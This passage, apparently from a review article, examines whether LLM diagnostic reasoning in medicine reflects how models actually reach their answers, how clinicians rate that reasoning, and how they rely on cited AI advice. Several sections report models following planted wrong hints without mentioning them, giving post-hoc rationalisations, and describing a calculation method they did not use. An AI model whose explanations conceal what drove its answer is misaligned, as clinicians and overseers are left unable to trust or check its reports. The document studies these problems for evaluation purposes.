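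Removing a cited concept changed the model's answer 21.2% of the time when the answer was correct and 39.8% of the time when it was incorrect. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But a clear case usually has several findings that support the same diagnosis, and a good physician would also keep that diagnosis without one of them. Wrong answers tend to be less stable, so they will sometimes change even when the tester deletes something irrelevant. The score does not subtract how often answers would change with nothing removed, so it cannot separate reliance on a concept from inconsistency. The scores were lowest for the models and questions with the most consistent answers, as would be expected if inconsistency raised them.

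*Walk the Talk?* (2025) tests this more directly by estimating how much each patient finding affects a model's answers to MedQA questions and comparing this with how often that finding appears as a reason in the model's explanations. GPT-3.5's explanations matched its behaviour moderately well, with a score of 0.50, though the uncertainty was wide (0.18 to 0.77). The other models' explanations matched less well. For one question, the patient's mental status on arrival affected Claude's answer more than any other finding, but none of Claude's explanations mentioned it. Redundancy cannot explain this omission, and a clinician reading the explanations would not know that mental status had influenced the answer.

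### Reversing what the reasoning implies

Most edits in the tests so far left the original answer defensible, but those in *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) called for a different answer. The study used LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, two small medical models that answer questions about X-rays and scans. For each question, another model changed a single clinical detail in the reasoning. For instance, if LLaVA-Med had written that the heart looked enlarged, the edited reasoning might say that it did not, and the answer to "Is the heart enlarged?" should then change from yes to no.

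A model might follow the edited text because its reasoning determines its answer, or because it defers to whatever text it receives. To tell these apart, Bhowal and colleagues presented the same edit in two ways. They either put it in the prompt, labelled "Evidence", or put it where the model's own reasoning would go and let the model continue straight to the answer. The table shows how often the model changed its answer to the one the edit implied.

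| Model | Edit shown as evidence | Edit in place of the model's own reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 33.3% | 73.5% |
| MedGemma | 55.9% | 61.6% |

Rewording the reasoning without changing any clinical detail altered at most 3.3% of answers, so the models were responding to the content. LLaVA-Med also followed the text more readily when it was presented as the model's own reasoning than as outside evidence, whereas deference to outside evidence would produce the opposite. When the researchers removed an instruction to trust the evidence, LLaVA-Med changed its answer about as often as before, but MedGemma did so 9 percentage points less often. That instruction therefore accounted for about a sixth of MedGemma's apparent use of the evidence.

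Telling a model that it wrote the text had a different effect from putting the text in its reasoning. LLaVA-Med adopted 16.0% of the edits under the label "your own earlier finding", fewer than under any other label. A test that pastes a model's reasoning back into the prompt can therefore greatly understate the reasoning's influence.

By this measure, the reasoning determined most of the answers that the edit should have changed. The models' reasoning was very short, though, averaging 11 words for LLaVA-Med and 30 for MedGemma. A sentence saying the heart is not enlarged practically gives the answer, so following it takes little reasoning. The test also doesn't show where the original reasoning came from. A model could first guess "enlarged", write a sentence to match, and then base its answer on that sentence. The result also varied with the detail edited. LLaVA-Med followed the edit 86.0%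 of the time when it concerned whether an abnormality was present, but only 17.2% of the time when it swapped left and right, a distinction that would matter a good deal to a surgeon reading the explanation.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Afolabi and colleagues also repeated both of the classic ways to sway a model's answer. Making B the correct option in every example no longer worked, and the three models wrongly chose B only 1% to 2% of the time. But when the prompt ended with a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct, ChatGPT-5 chose that option for 74% of the questions, Claude 4.1 Opus for 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models' almost never did, though the software that searched for mentions could have missed subtle ones. In a clinic, a referral letter that names the wrong diagnosis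 could act as such a hint, and the model could then defend that diagnosis without mentioning the letter.

Researchers dispute whether this makes the reasoning unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests mistake incomplete explanations for false ones. A model computes many things at once, so any readable account has to leave some of them out. They gave small open models general-knowledge questions with hints, and found that at least 80% of the explanations failed the usual test. In a further test of the explanations that had failed, replacing all of the reasoning with three dots changed more than 20% of answers in many settings, and 60% in one. So some of this reasoning influenced the answer, even though it never mentioned the hint.

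They also find that the hint can affect the answer by changing the reasoning. A referral letter that suggests gallstones might lead a model to write mainly about the findings that fit gallstones, without mentioning the letter, and those sentences might then lead it to the diagnosis.

Their remaining argument is that models often mention the hint if they explain themselves several times. With a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for one model, Gemma-3-4B, and below 50% for the others. This is less reassuring than it sounds. If a model mentions the hint in only 13% of its explanations, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is

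$$1-(1-0.13)^{16}\approx 89\%$$

A clinician normally reads one explanation, which in this example would omit the hint 87% of the time. When the hint was a hidden data tag or a mark beside an option, extra attempts made almost no difference.

Barez and colleagues agree that hint tests can overstate the problem, and they do not expect reasoning to record every internal computation. They consider an explanation faithful if its steps matter to the conclusion, the conclusion depends on those steps, the logic is sound, and no critical cause is left out. A hint that changes the answer is a critical cause. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all written reasoning is faithful. The two groups disagree largely about whether to call an explanation faithful when its steps had some influence on the answer but it leaves out the main reason. Either way, such an explanation does not tell a clinician the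 main reason the system suggested gallstones.

Barez and colleagues also consider the practical defence that written reasoning can help a doctor check a diagnosis even when the model reached it another way. They reply that the reasoning may also encourage too much trust and hide systematic errors. They used GPT-4o to sort 1,000 recent papers on written reasoning and found that 21.7% relied on it as a true account of the model's computation. Among the 35 medical papers, the share was 40%.

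The case for written reasoning is probably strongest for difficult problems. Barez and colleagues cite work suggesting that models need intermediate steps for complex tasks, in which case the text is part of the computation. Exam questions may be a poor test of this, since a strong model can answer many of them without intermediate steps. Bolla and colleagues found that removing cited concepts mattered more on harder questions, but they had only 23 hard questions, and the models' answers to those were also less stable.

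### Looking inside the model

All these tests infer a model's internal process from its outputs, but researchers with access to its internal activations can sometimes check that process directly. Barez and colleagues describe how Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined an approximate sum with memorized facts about pairs of numbers. When prompted to explain how it had done the sum, it gave the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one. The researchers also gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to find an intermediate value that would lead to 4.

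Lindsey and colleagues also traced a diagnostic question in the same study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The patient is 30 weeks pregnant and has pain in the upper right abdomen, high blood pressure and mildly abnormal liver tests. When asked for one more symptom to ask about, Claude 3.5 Haiku named visual disturbances. Internal features that represent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active, although the question never names the condition. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which would fit a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder.

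This is good evidence that the model went through a diagnosis to reach the symptom, as a physician would. But it is a single example, and the model did not write the diagnosis down, so the experiment tests its unwritten reasoning rather than an explanation a clinician would see. Basu and Chakraborty tested three small open models on MedQA and found that the final answer drew on the written reasoning in almost the same way when its sentences were shuffled. However, they measured only the models' attention patterns, which do not establish what caused the answer. In an October 2026 review, Jiang and colleagues found no clinical study that traced the causes of an answer through a model's internal representations or measured how far these diverge from the written reasoning.

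Better models may not close the gap between the written reasoning and how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues cite work suggesting that more advanced models may just hide this gap better.

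## How do clinicians judge whether AI diagnostic reasoning is interpretable?

Clinicians cannot run experiments on a model while seeing patients, so they read its reasoning and judge whether it is good medicine, much as they would with a trainee's. Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024) argued in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* that this could help clinicians decide whether to trust an answer, provided the model set out its reasoning the way doctors do.

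The study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with five prompts. One asked for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and the other four were each modeled on a method clinicians use. In differential diagnosis, the clinician lists the possible diseases and narrows them down. Intuitive reasoning matches findings to diseases by association, analytical reasoning works from the mechanism of disease, and Bayesian reasoning updates the probability of a disease with each finding. Every prompt included two worked examples.

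The test set contained 518 diagnostic questions from MedQA with the answer options removed, so the models had to name the disease themselves. Errors in GPT-4's interface reduced its set to 498. Physicians graded the answers.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step | 46% | 76% |
| Intuitive | 48% | 77% |
| Analytical | 40% | 78% |
| Differential diagnosis | 38% | 78% |
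| Bayesian | 42% | 72% |

GPT-3.5 did clearly worse with the analytical and differential prompts. GPT-4's scores did not differ statistically significantly between prompts. On about 300 harder cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it scored 38% with the ordinary prompt and 34% with the differential one.

GPT-4 could therefore write in any of these styles at roughly the same accuracy. Savage and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The model may work so differently from people that human reasoning methods don't help it. It may already have been as accurate as the case descriptions allowed. Or it may have settled on a diagnosis first and then explained it "post-hoc in the desired diagnostic reasoning format". The accuracy figures are consistent with all three.

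### What an error in the rationale is worth

Two physicians on the study team read 100 of GPT-4's differential-diagnosis rationales without seeing the question, the correct answer or the grade. They found false logic or inaccurate statements in 65% of the rationales for wrong answers and 18% of the rationales for right answers.

Those rates show how much a careful reader could learn. Suppose GPT-4 is right 78% of the time, as it was with this prompt. The chance that an answer is wrong, given a flawed rationale, is

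$$\frac{0.65\times0.22}{0.65\times0.22+0.18\times0.78}\approx50\%$$

By the same method, an answer with no visible flaw has about an 89% chance of being right. Reading the rationale would therefore raise a physician's confidence from 78% to 89% if it looked sound, and lower it to about 50% if it didn't.

These figures are rough. The paper also reports an average of 0.11 false statements per right answer, which is inconsistent with the 18%, because one false statement in each of 18% of rationales would make the average at least 0.18. The reviewers had not seen the case, so they could not catch a rationale that misstated the patient's symptoms. A treating physician might, but a busy one may not be looking for errors as the reviewers were. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a newer one may make fewer visible errors when its answer is wrong.

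Savage and colleagues claim that a clinical rationale gives physicians a way to assess whether an answer is true or false. Their evidence supports this, and would do so even if GPT-4 had picked every diagnosis before writing its explanation, because an explanation written to justify a wrong answer can still expose the error. People who defend a wrong diagnosis from the patient's findings often misstate something, and the same seems to be true of text that a model generates to fit a wrong answer.

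A stronger claim is that the rationale reveals how the model decided. Savage and colleagues define interpretability as letting a person "explore qualitative relationships between inputs and outputs", which is closer to this stronger claim. But they did not test whether the findings named in a rationale influenced the diagnosis.

The team's own Bayesian prompt shows how text can follow the form of a method without its substance. In one worked example, an 80-year-old woman becomes breathless after hip surgery. The probability of fat embolism (fat from the bone marrow blocking small blood vessels) starts at 0.05%. It rises to 5% because she has petechiae, tiny spots of bleeding in the skin, then to 10% because of her altered mental state, and to 60% because of the surgery. In real Bayesian reasoning, each finding multiplies the odds by a *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more common the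 finding is in people with the disease than in people without it:

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\text{likelihood ratio}$$

The first step implies a ratio of about 105 and the last a ratio of 13.5. The example doesn't state either ratio or cite a source for them, so a reader cannot check the calculation. The other Bayesian example gives probabilities for Dressler syndrome, an inflammation around the heart, until the last one, which is for a heart attack, but it still concludes that the patient has Dressler syndrome. A hurried reader could easily accept both examples because they look like Bayesian reasoning.

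### How researchers collect clinicians' judgments

Clinicians often use rating scales. Separately from their hint and removal tests, Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians rate the answers of ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 medical questions from Reddit. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models' averages for logical consistency were almost identical, at 4.10, 4.06 and 4.02. Their averages for medical accuracy differed more, at 4.03, 3.65 and 3.49. On exam questions, the same models had usually followed a wrong hint, and two of them almost never mentioned it. The Reddit test contained no hints, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a model that scores well for consistency can still follow a wrong hint without saying so.

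The physicians' ratings were only moderately reliable. Their intraclass correlation was 0.49, on a scale where 1 means that raters agree perfectly and 0 means that differences between raters swamp any difference between answers. That figure is for the average of all five physicians. The standard formula for converting it to a single rater gives

$$\frac{0.49}{5-4\times0.49}\approx0.16$$

In practice, usually only one physician reads the answer.

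Pairwise comparison avoids some of this difficulty. Raters see two unlabelled answers side by side and choose the better one, so they don't have to agree on what deserves a score of 4. However, this only shows which answer is better, and both may still be poor.

Researchers can also compare a model's explanation with one written by an expert. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024) assembled two collections for this purpose in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions*. JAMA Clinical Challenge has 1,524 difficult real cases from the *JAMA* journals, and Medbullets has 308 simulated exam questions. In both, an expert explains why one option is right and the others are wrong.

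To test explanations, Chen and colleagues told each model the correct answer and asked it to justify that answer. The explanations were therefore rationalizations of answers the models did not have to work out. Even so, graders with advanced degrees in medicine or healthcare gave 30 of GPT-4's explanations high average scores for correctness (4.45) and relevance (4.61). The average was lower for completeness (3.35), meaning how convincingly the explanation dealt with every option.

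Automatic scores were a poor substitute for these graders. Chen and colleagues calculated eleven, most of which measure how closely an explanation matches the expert's text or the question. All eleven correlated negatively with the human scores for completeness (−0.04 to −0.37), and the highest correlation with correctness was 0.32. With 30 examples, most of these correlations are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The consistency score ranked the small model MedAlpaca first, although its output only repeated pieces of the question and was not a valid explanation.

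A more structured approach is to break the reference into steps and count how many appear in the model's reasoning. MedR-Bench, the benchmark presented in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (2025), takes its reference steps from published case reports. If a report contains $M$ steps, and $f_i$ is 1 when the model's text includes step $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, then

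$$\text{completeness}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}f_i$$

The benchmark also scores factuality (whether each useful step agrees with medical knowledge) and efficiency (the share of steps that add something new). An automated system does the scoring.

Suppose the reference reasoning for giving a traveller acetazolamide has four steps, including checking kidney function and considering the speed of the climb. A model that omits only the kidney check scores 75%, the same as one that omits only the speed of the climb. Everything each model includes may be correct.

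### What the scores cover

In their October 2026 review, Jiang and colleagues provisionally divide clinical reasoning into six qualities and ask which ones existing instruments can score.

| Quality | What an evaluator looks for | Main gap in current instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Problem representation | A summary that picks out the important features of the case | Mostly designed for doctors' notes, with little testing on LLMs |
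| Differential and management reasoning | Sensible alternatives and a defensible plan | A match with reference reasoning does not show what caused the answer |
| Reasoning over time | Correct order of events and recognition of trends | No test of whether a later record replaces an earlier one |
| Counterfactual reasoning | A different diagnosis when a decisive fact changes | Short paired cases in one specialty |
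| Calibrated uncertainty | "Possible" findings remain possible, not definite | No scoring for uncertainty that should change as records accumulate |
| Faithfulness | Stated steps that produced the answer | One clinical study, on multiple-choice questions |

Even human reasoning is hard to score reliably. IDEA, an instrument for grading medical students' admission notes, had intraclass correlations between 0.53 and 0.64, though a revised version reached 0.84.

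Automated scoring can look more reliable than it is. Jiang and colleagues describe MedThink-Bench, in which an LLM judge compares a model's reasoning with experts' step-by-step rationales for 500 questions. The judge's scores correlate strongly with clinicians' scores, but a judge that always scored one point too high would correlate perfectly. Jiang and colleagues also cite an audit of 21 LLM judges in which simple percentage agreement was 33 to 41 points higher than agreement corrected for chance.

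Counting every checklist item equally hides dangerous omissions. In another study in the review, Ismail and colleagues wrote weighted checklists for five difficult scenarios. Models satisfied 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes items but only 32% to 42% of the items critical to safety. A clinician would find such an answer thorough and might not notice that it omitted an urgent referral.

None of these methods can detect unfaithful reasoning, because they all score only the written text. A paragraph that justifies an answer after the fact gets the same score as an identical one that reports what produced the answer, no matter how expert the reader. Jiang and colleagues note that instruments for trainees generally assume that what people write meaningfully reflects their thinking, and that this assumption is much less reliable for an LLM. They recommend testing faithfulness separately, through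 experiments on the model.

### Two comparisons with opposite results

In June 2026, two groups reported physicians' verdicts on OpenEvidence and general-purpose models and reached opposite conclusions. A team at NYU Langone Health published *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* in *Nature Medicine*. Later that month, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that physicians preferred OpenEvidence on a set of questions called Real-POCQi.

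| | *Nature Medicine* study | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Real clinical questions | 100, from an organisation's ChatGPT service | 620, from OpenEvidence, lightly reworded |
| Graders | 12 physicians at one institution, three per answer | 149 physicians in 36 states, matched to questions by specialty |
| Method | Each answer scored alone | Two unlabelled answers compared |
| Qualities graded | Correctness, clarity, completeness, safety | Accuracy, clinical utility, completeness, source quality, verifiability |
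| General-purpose models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Clinical tools | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence |

Neither study asked physicians to rate diagnostic reasoning itself. Many Real-POCQi questions are simple lookups, such as what size distinguishes a lung nodule from a mass.

The *Nature Medicine* study also used two public benchmarks, with three AI models as judges. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the scores. On licensing exam questions, Gemini got 97.4% right, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. On HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with physician-written scoring criteria, GPT scored 88.0%, OpenEvidence 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%.

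Both companies objected. According to Spichak, OpenEvidence called for a retraction, arguing that general-purpose models may have been trained on the benchmark questions. It also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying it had refused the researchers' request for access to its system to build a competing product. UpToDate criticised the study for using a small sample that others could not reproduce and for lacking a rigorous clinical standard. Eric Oermann, the study's senior researcher, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the journal and their institution required.

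The objection about training data does not apply in the same way to the 100 real questions, which the researchers added after peer reviewers raised a similar concern about the benchmarks. Two outside experts told Spichak these questions were the most compelling part of the study. One of them, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, also thought overall impressions would favour general-purpose models because they are more fluent. But the companies' point about reproducibility is fair, because the team published only a sample of the real questions.

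Feng and colleagues are not affiliated with OpenEvidence, and they published all their questions, answers and ratings. But the company helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. About half of those had OpenEvidence accounts. Physicians without accounts also preferred OpenEvidence's answers, but by a smaller margin.

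The other side has commercial interests too. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the *Nature Medicine* study, discloses that Oermann consults for Google, which makes Gemini.

### Why the results differ

Feng and colleagues suggest that the source of the questions may explain much of the disagreement, since clinicians may ask ChatGPT and OpenEvidence for different kinds of help. Each product did best on questions originally asked of it. Feng and colleagues also give other possible reasons, including their larger and more varied group of graders, matching by specialty and direct comparison.

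The choice of questions cannot fully explain the studies' different results, because both used HealthBench. In the *Nature Medicine* study, OpenEvidence scored far below the general-purpose models on HealthBench, but when Feng and colleagues showed physicians answers to 187 HealthBench questions, the physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answers on every quality.

Bias in the AI judges is not a sufficient explanation either. Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 repeat the physicians' comparisons. The three models generally agreed with the physicians on which system was best, but much less on how the others ranked. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other, averaged 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers. Combining the three judges gave −0.07. The disagreement is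 smaller than these figures suggest, because with only four systems to rank, swapping one pair lowers tau by a third, and the physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally on accuracy.

The studies still differ in how answers were judged, by fixed criteria or by a free choice between two answers, and in which versions of the products they tested. Vishwanath and colleagues collected OpenEvidence's answers in September 2025. The exam scores for OpenEvidence and UpToDate are identical in the earlier and published versions of the team's paper, although the team had switched to newer general-purpose models by publication. The clinical tools' older answers probably stayed in the comparison. Feng and colleagues used the version of OpenEvidence available in June 2026.

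The dispute about which product gives better answers therefore remains open. Only Feng and colleagues asked physicians to judge the evidence.

### Rating sources without seeing them

Feng and colleagues measured preferences with a *win difference*:

$$\text{win difference}=\frac{\text{wins}-\text{losses}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

The win difference is 100% for a system that physicians always prefer and −100% for one that always loses. Two thirds of the physicians saw only the text of the answers, and the others also saw the citations. The table gives the win difference in percentage points, first for text alone and then with citations.

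| System | Accuracy | Source quality | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 24.7 → 35.7 | 38.8 → 59.3 | 26.2 → 59.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 → −15.3 | −22.1 → −21.4 | −18.0 → −5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 → −11.2 | −14.1 → −30.1 | −8.6 → −34.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 → −9.3 | −2.7 → −7.8 | 0.5 → −20.0 |

The first group had to decide which answer had "more authoritative source material" without seeing any references, so they could judge only by the wording, such as whether a sentence named a guideline. OpenEvidence's 38.8-point lead in that group therefore measures how well sourced its wording made it seem. LLM judges had the same difficulty when Ahmed and colleagues asked them to rate verifiability without telling them which references were real.

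Showing the citations more than doubled OpenEvidence's lead on verifiability. Its lead on accuracy also grew, although the text of the answers was the same. That increase could be due to chance, since different physicians saw the two versions and the margins of error overlap. The citations may also have helped physicians confirm what they read, or made the answers look more accurate. Feng and colleagues also warn that citation style could reveal which system wrote an answer. Physicians took a median of 127 seconds to rate a pair of answers on all five qualities, which left little time to open sources.

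Length also influenced the ratings. GPT-5.5 usually gave the shorter of the two answers. Its win difference for accuracy was −23.2 points when its answer was shorter and 2.1 points when it was longer. Longer answers may contain more correct detail or just look more authoritative.

When two physicians rated the same pair of answers, they often disagreed. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the qualities and only 0.09 for verifiability. Feng and colleagues also report that 74% to 77% of ratings agreed, but they counted any two ratings within one point on a five-point scale as agreement. Two people choosing ratings at random would agree by that standard 52% of the time.

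Physicians as a group therefore found OpenEvidence easier to verify, but any two of them hardly agreed on which of two particular answers was easier. They may have used different criteria, such as how many links an answer has, how short it is, or whether it matches what they already know. The study also had no answer key, so it cannot show whether the answers they found easier to verify were more often right.

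## Does seeing the evidence help clinicians separate right answers from wrong ones?

Ratings measure what clinicians think of an answer, but patient outcomes depend on what clinicians do after seeing it. A physician with *appropriate reliance* should switch from a wrong drug when the system names the right one, and keep the right drug when the system names a wrong one. Researchers can measure this by having clinicians answer a question alone, then showing them the system's advice and letting them revise.

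Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates for such experiments. The *adoption rate*, which they call relative AI reliance, covers cases where the person started out wrong and the advice was right:

$$\text{adoption rate}=\frac{\text{cases where the person switched to the right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right}}$$

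The *resistance rate*, which they call relative self-reliance, covers cases where the person started out right and the advice was wrong:

$$\text{resistance rate}=\frac{\text{cases where the person kept the right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong}}$$

Both rates exclude cases where the person and the system agreed from the start, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the advice. Someone who accepts all advice has an adoption rate of 100% and a resistance rate of 0%, and someone who ignores all advice has the reverse. Evidence that helps clinicians tell right answers from wrong ones should therefore raise one rate without lowering the other by a similar amount.

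Overall accuracy can hide a failure to separate right answers from wrong ones. If a system is right more often than its users, they can improve their scores just by deferring to it. The two rates are not a settled standard, though. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, lists them among three main approaches and notes that little research has tested whether these measures are valid across fields.

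Schemmer and colleagues measured these rates in 200 people recruited online, who had to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. For half of them, the system also highlighted the words that had most influenced its verdict. The highlighting raised the adoption rate from 29.6% to 38.9%, while the resistance rate went from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference well within chance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led people to adopt correct advice more often than explanations that only highlighted features, but to resist wrong advice less often than no explanation did. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, and people overrode wrong advice about as often with them (37.7%) as without (40.0%). The effect of explanations on how often people followed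 advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so this small gain does not show that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

### When the advice comes with no evidence

People also follow wrong advice from systems that show no evidence. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms classified correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

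The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the readings. The experiment therefore shows that wrong advice can mislead even experts, but not how often it does so in practice.

Sánchez also reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who received LLM suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those whose suggestions had no planted errors. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert, so part of the problem may be how people take advice from any source.

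One possible explanation, which Sánchez presents as untested, is that some advice takes too much work to check. A radiologist can quickly inspect a region that software has flagged, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making it. If so, a cited passage should help, because reading a paragraph is easier than working through the case again.

### The CORA study

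In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues studied how physicians respond to advice that comes with citations. They used CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant), a dermatology system they had built. CORA searches clinical guidelines and a textbook, and a model judges whether the passages found are enough to answer the question. If they are not, CORA rewrites the query to fill the gap and searches again, for up to three rounds. Another model, Llama-4 Scout, then receives the ten best passages, chooses an answer and lists the passages it used.

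That list is the model's own report, and the model probably did not need the passages for most questions. Retrieval raised Llama 4's accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points on the exam questions from which the researchers drew their sample.

The 46 physicians came from 21 countries and worked in dermatology, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. The physicians first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages. They had to say whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer. The instructions, repeated above every rating, were to judge support separately from whether the answer seemed correct. Finally, they kept or changed their original answer.

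Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Physicians changed a wrong answer to a right one in 110 decisions, and a right answer to a wrong one in 23. The overall adoption rate was 64.3% (110 of 171), and the overall resistance rate was 64.6% (31 of 48). Both rates differed greatly depending on whether the physician had judged at least one citation supportive.

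| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When physicians judged at least one citation supportive, they gave up a wrong answer 77% of the time and a right answer 65% of the time (15 of 23). When they judged none supportive, they gave up wrong answers 34% of the time and right answers 8% of the time. Physicians were therefore much more likely to change their answer when they perceived support, whether their original answer was right or wrong.

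Physicians' judgments of whether the citations supported CORA's answers only partly separated its right answers from its wrong ones. In the 219 decisions where the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right, physicians judged at least one citation supportive for 71% of CORA's right answers (121 of 171) and 48% of its wrong ones (23 of 48).

The 92% resistance rate is less impressive because physicians who saw no supportive citation kept 23 right answers but also failed to correct 33 wrong ones. Even among these disagreements, CORA was right twice as often as the physician (50 cases versus 25).

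CORA's accuracy across the 736 decisions works out to 87.5%, so physicians would have scored about five points higher if they had accepted every answer. Schemmer and colleagues also define a stricter standard, under which reliance is appropriate only if the person and the system together outperform either one alone. The physicians did not meet this standard, and accepting every answer would not have met it either. It would also have removed any chance of catching CORA's mistakes.

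### Did the citations change the physicians' minds?

The CORA experiment found that physicians adopted correct advice more often when they perceived support for it, but it did not show that perceived support "increased adoption of correct advice", as the abstract states. All 46 physicians saw citations with every answer, so nobody knows how often they would have followed the same wrong answers without citations. The radiologists in the mammography experiment followed wrong suggestions very often without seeing any evidence. The 15 physicians' answers that changed from right to wrong beside a "supportive" citation may therefore have changed anyway.

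The physicians also rated the citations themselves, after seeing CORA's answer; the researchers did not assign good or bad ones. Suppose a dermatologist is unsure between two types of rosacea and picks the right one. CORA names the other, and the name alone persuades the dermatologist, perhaps by bringing a forgotten feature to mind. The dermatologist then reads the cited passage generously, marks it as supportive and changes the answer. In the data, this looks the same as a case where the dermatologist switched because of the passage. Doubt about the original answer could also make a physician more likely both to see support in a citation and to switch. The instruction to rate support separately may have reduced this problem, but it cannot have removed it entirely.

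The resistance results also come from only 48 decisions, because CORA was seldom wrong when the physician was right. The 95% confidence intervals run from 17% to 53% with perceived support and from 79% to 100% without it. They do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

Some of the overall gain in accuracy could have come from a second look at the question. Chanda and colleagues had no group that reconsidered its answers without help, and none that used ordinary reference works.

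The setting differed from practice in ways that could push the results in either direction. Physicians had to read and rate every source, and software had highlighted the relevant sentences for them, so they probably checked more carefully than they would between appointments. But the researchers hid the names of the guidelines and textbook, and clinicians might defer even more to a passage they knew came from a respected guideline. The questions also came only from the 45% for which CORA had classified its evidence as sufficient.

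A cited source can support an answer marked wrong if the source itself is wrong, like the guideline with the misprinted dose of acetazolamide, or if the exam's answer key is out of date. Chanda and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that when CORA was wrong, "no cited source could have truly supported it". Some of the physicians who saw support for a wrong answer may have read the passage correctly. More often, the passage was probably on the right subject but lacked the detail needed to settle the question, which was also the most common fault when Zhang and colleagues tested quotations. More careful reading would expose a missing detail but not an error in the source.

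### Trust in citations that few people check

Outside such a study, readers can choose whether to look at the sources. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recorded how often people did so in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. They recruited 303 members of the public online, who asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see no citations, one or five. Some participants got links relevant to the answer, and others got links taken at random from other people's questions.

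Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8%. Checking meant only moving the mouse over the citation number, which displayed the web address.

According to the study's abstract, citations raised trust even when they were random, but the detailed results support this only weakly. After adjustment for participants' backgrounds, a valid citation raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citation. A random citation raised it by 0.27 points less, leaving a gain of about 0.13 points that could easily be chance. When participants checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations (7.55 against 7.73, not a significant difference).

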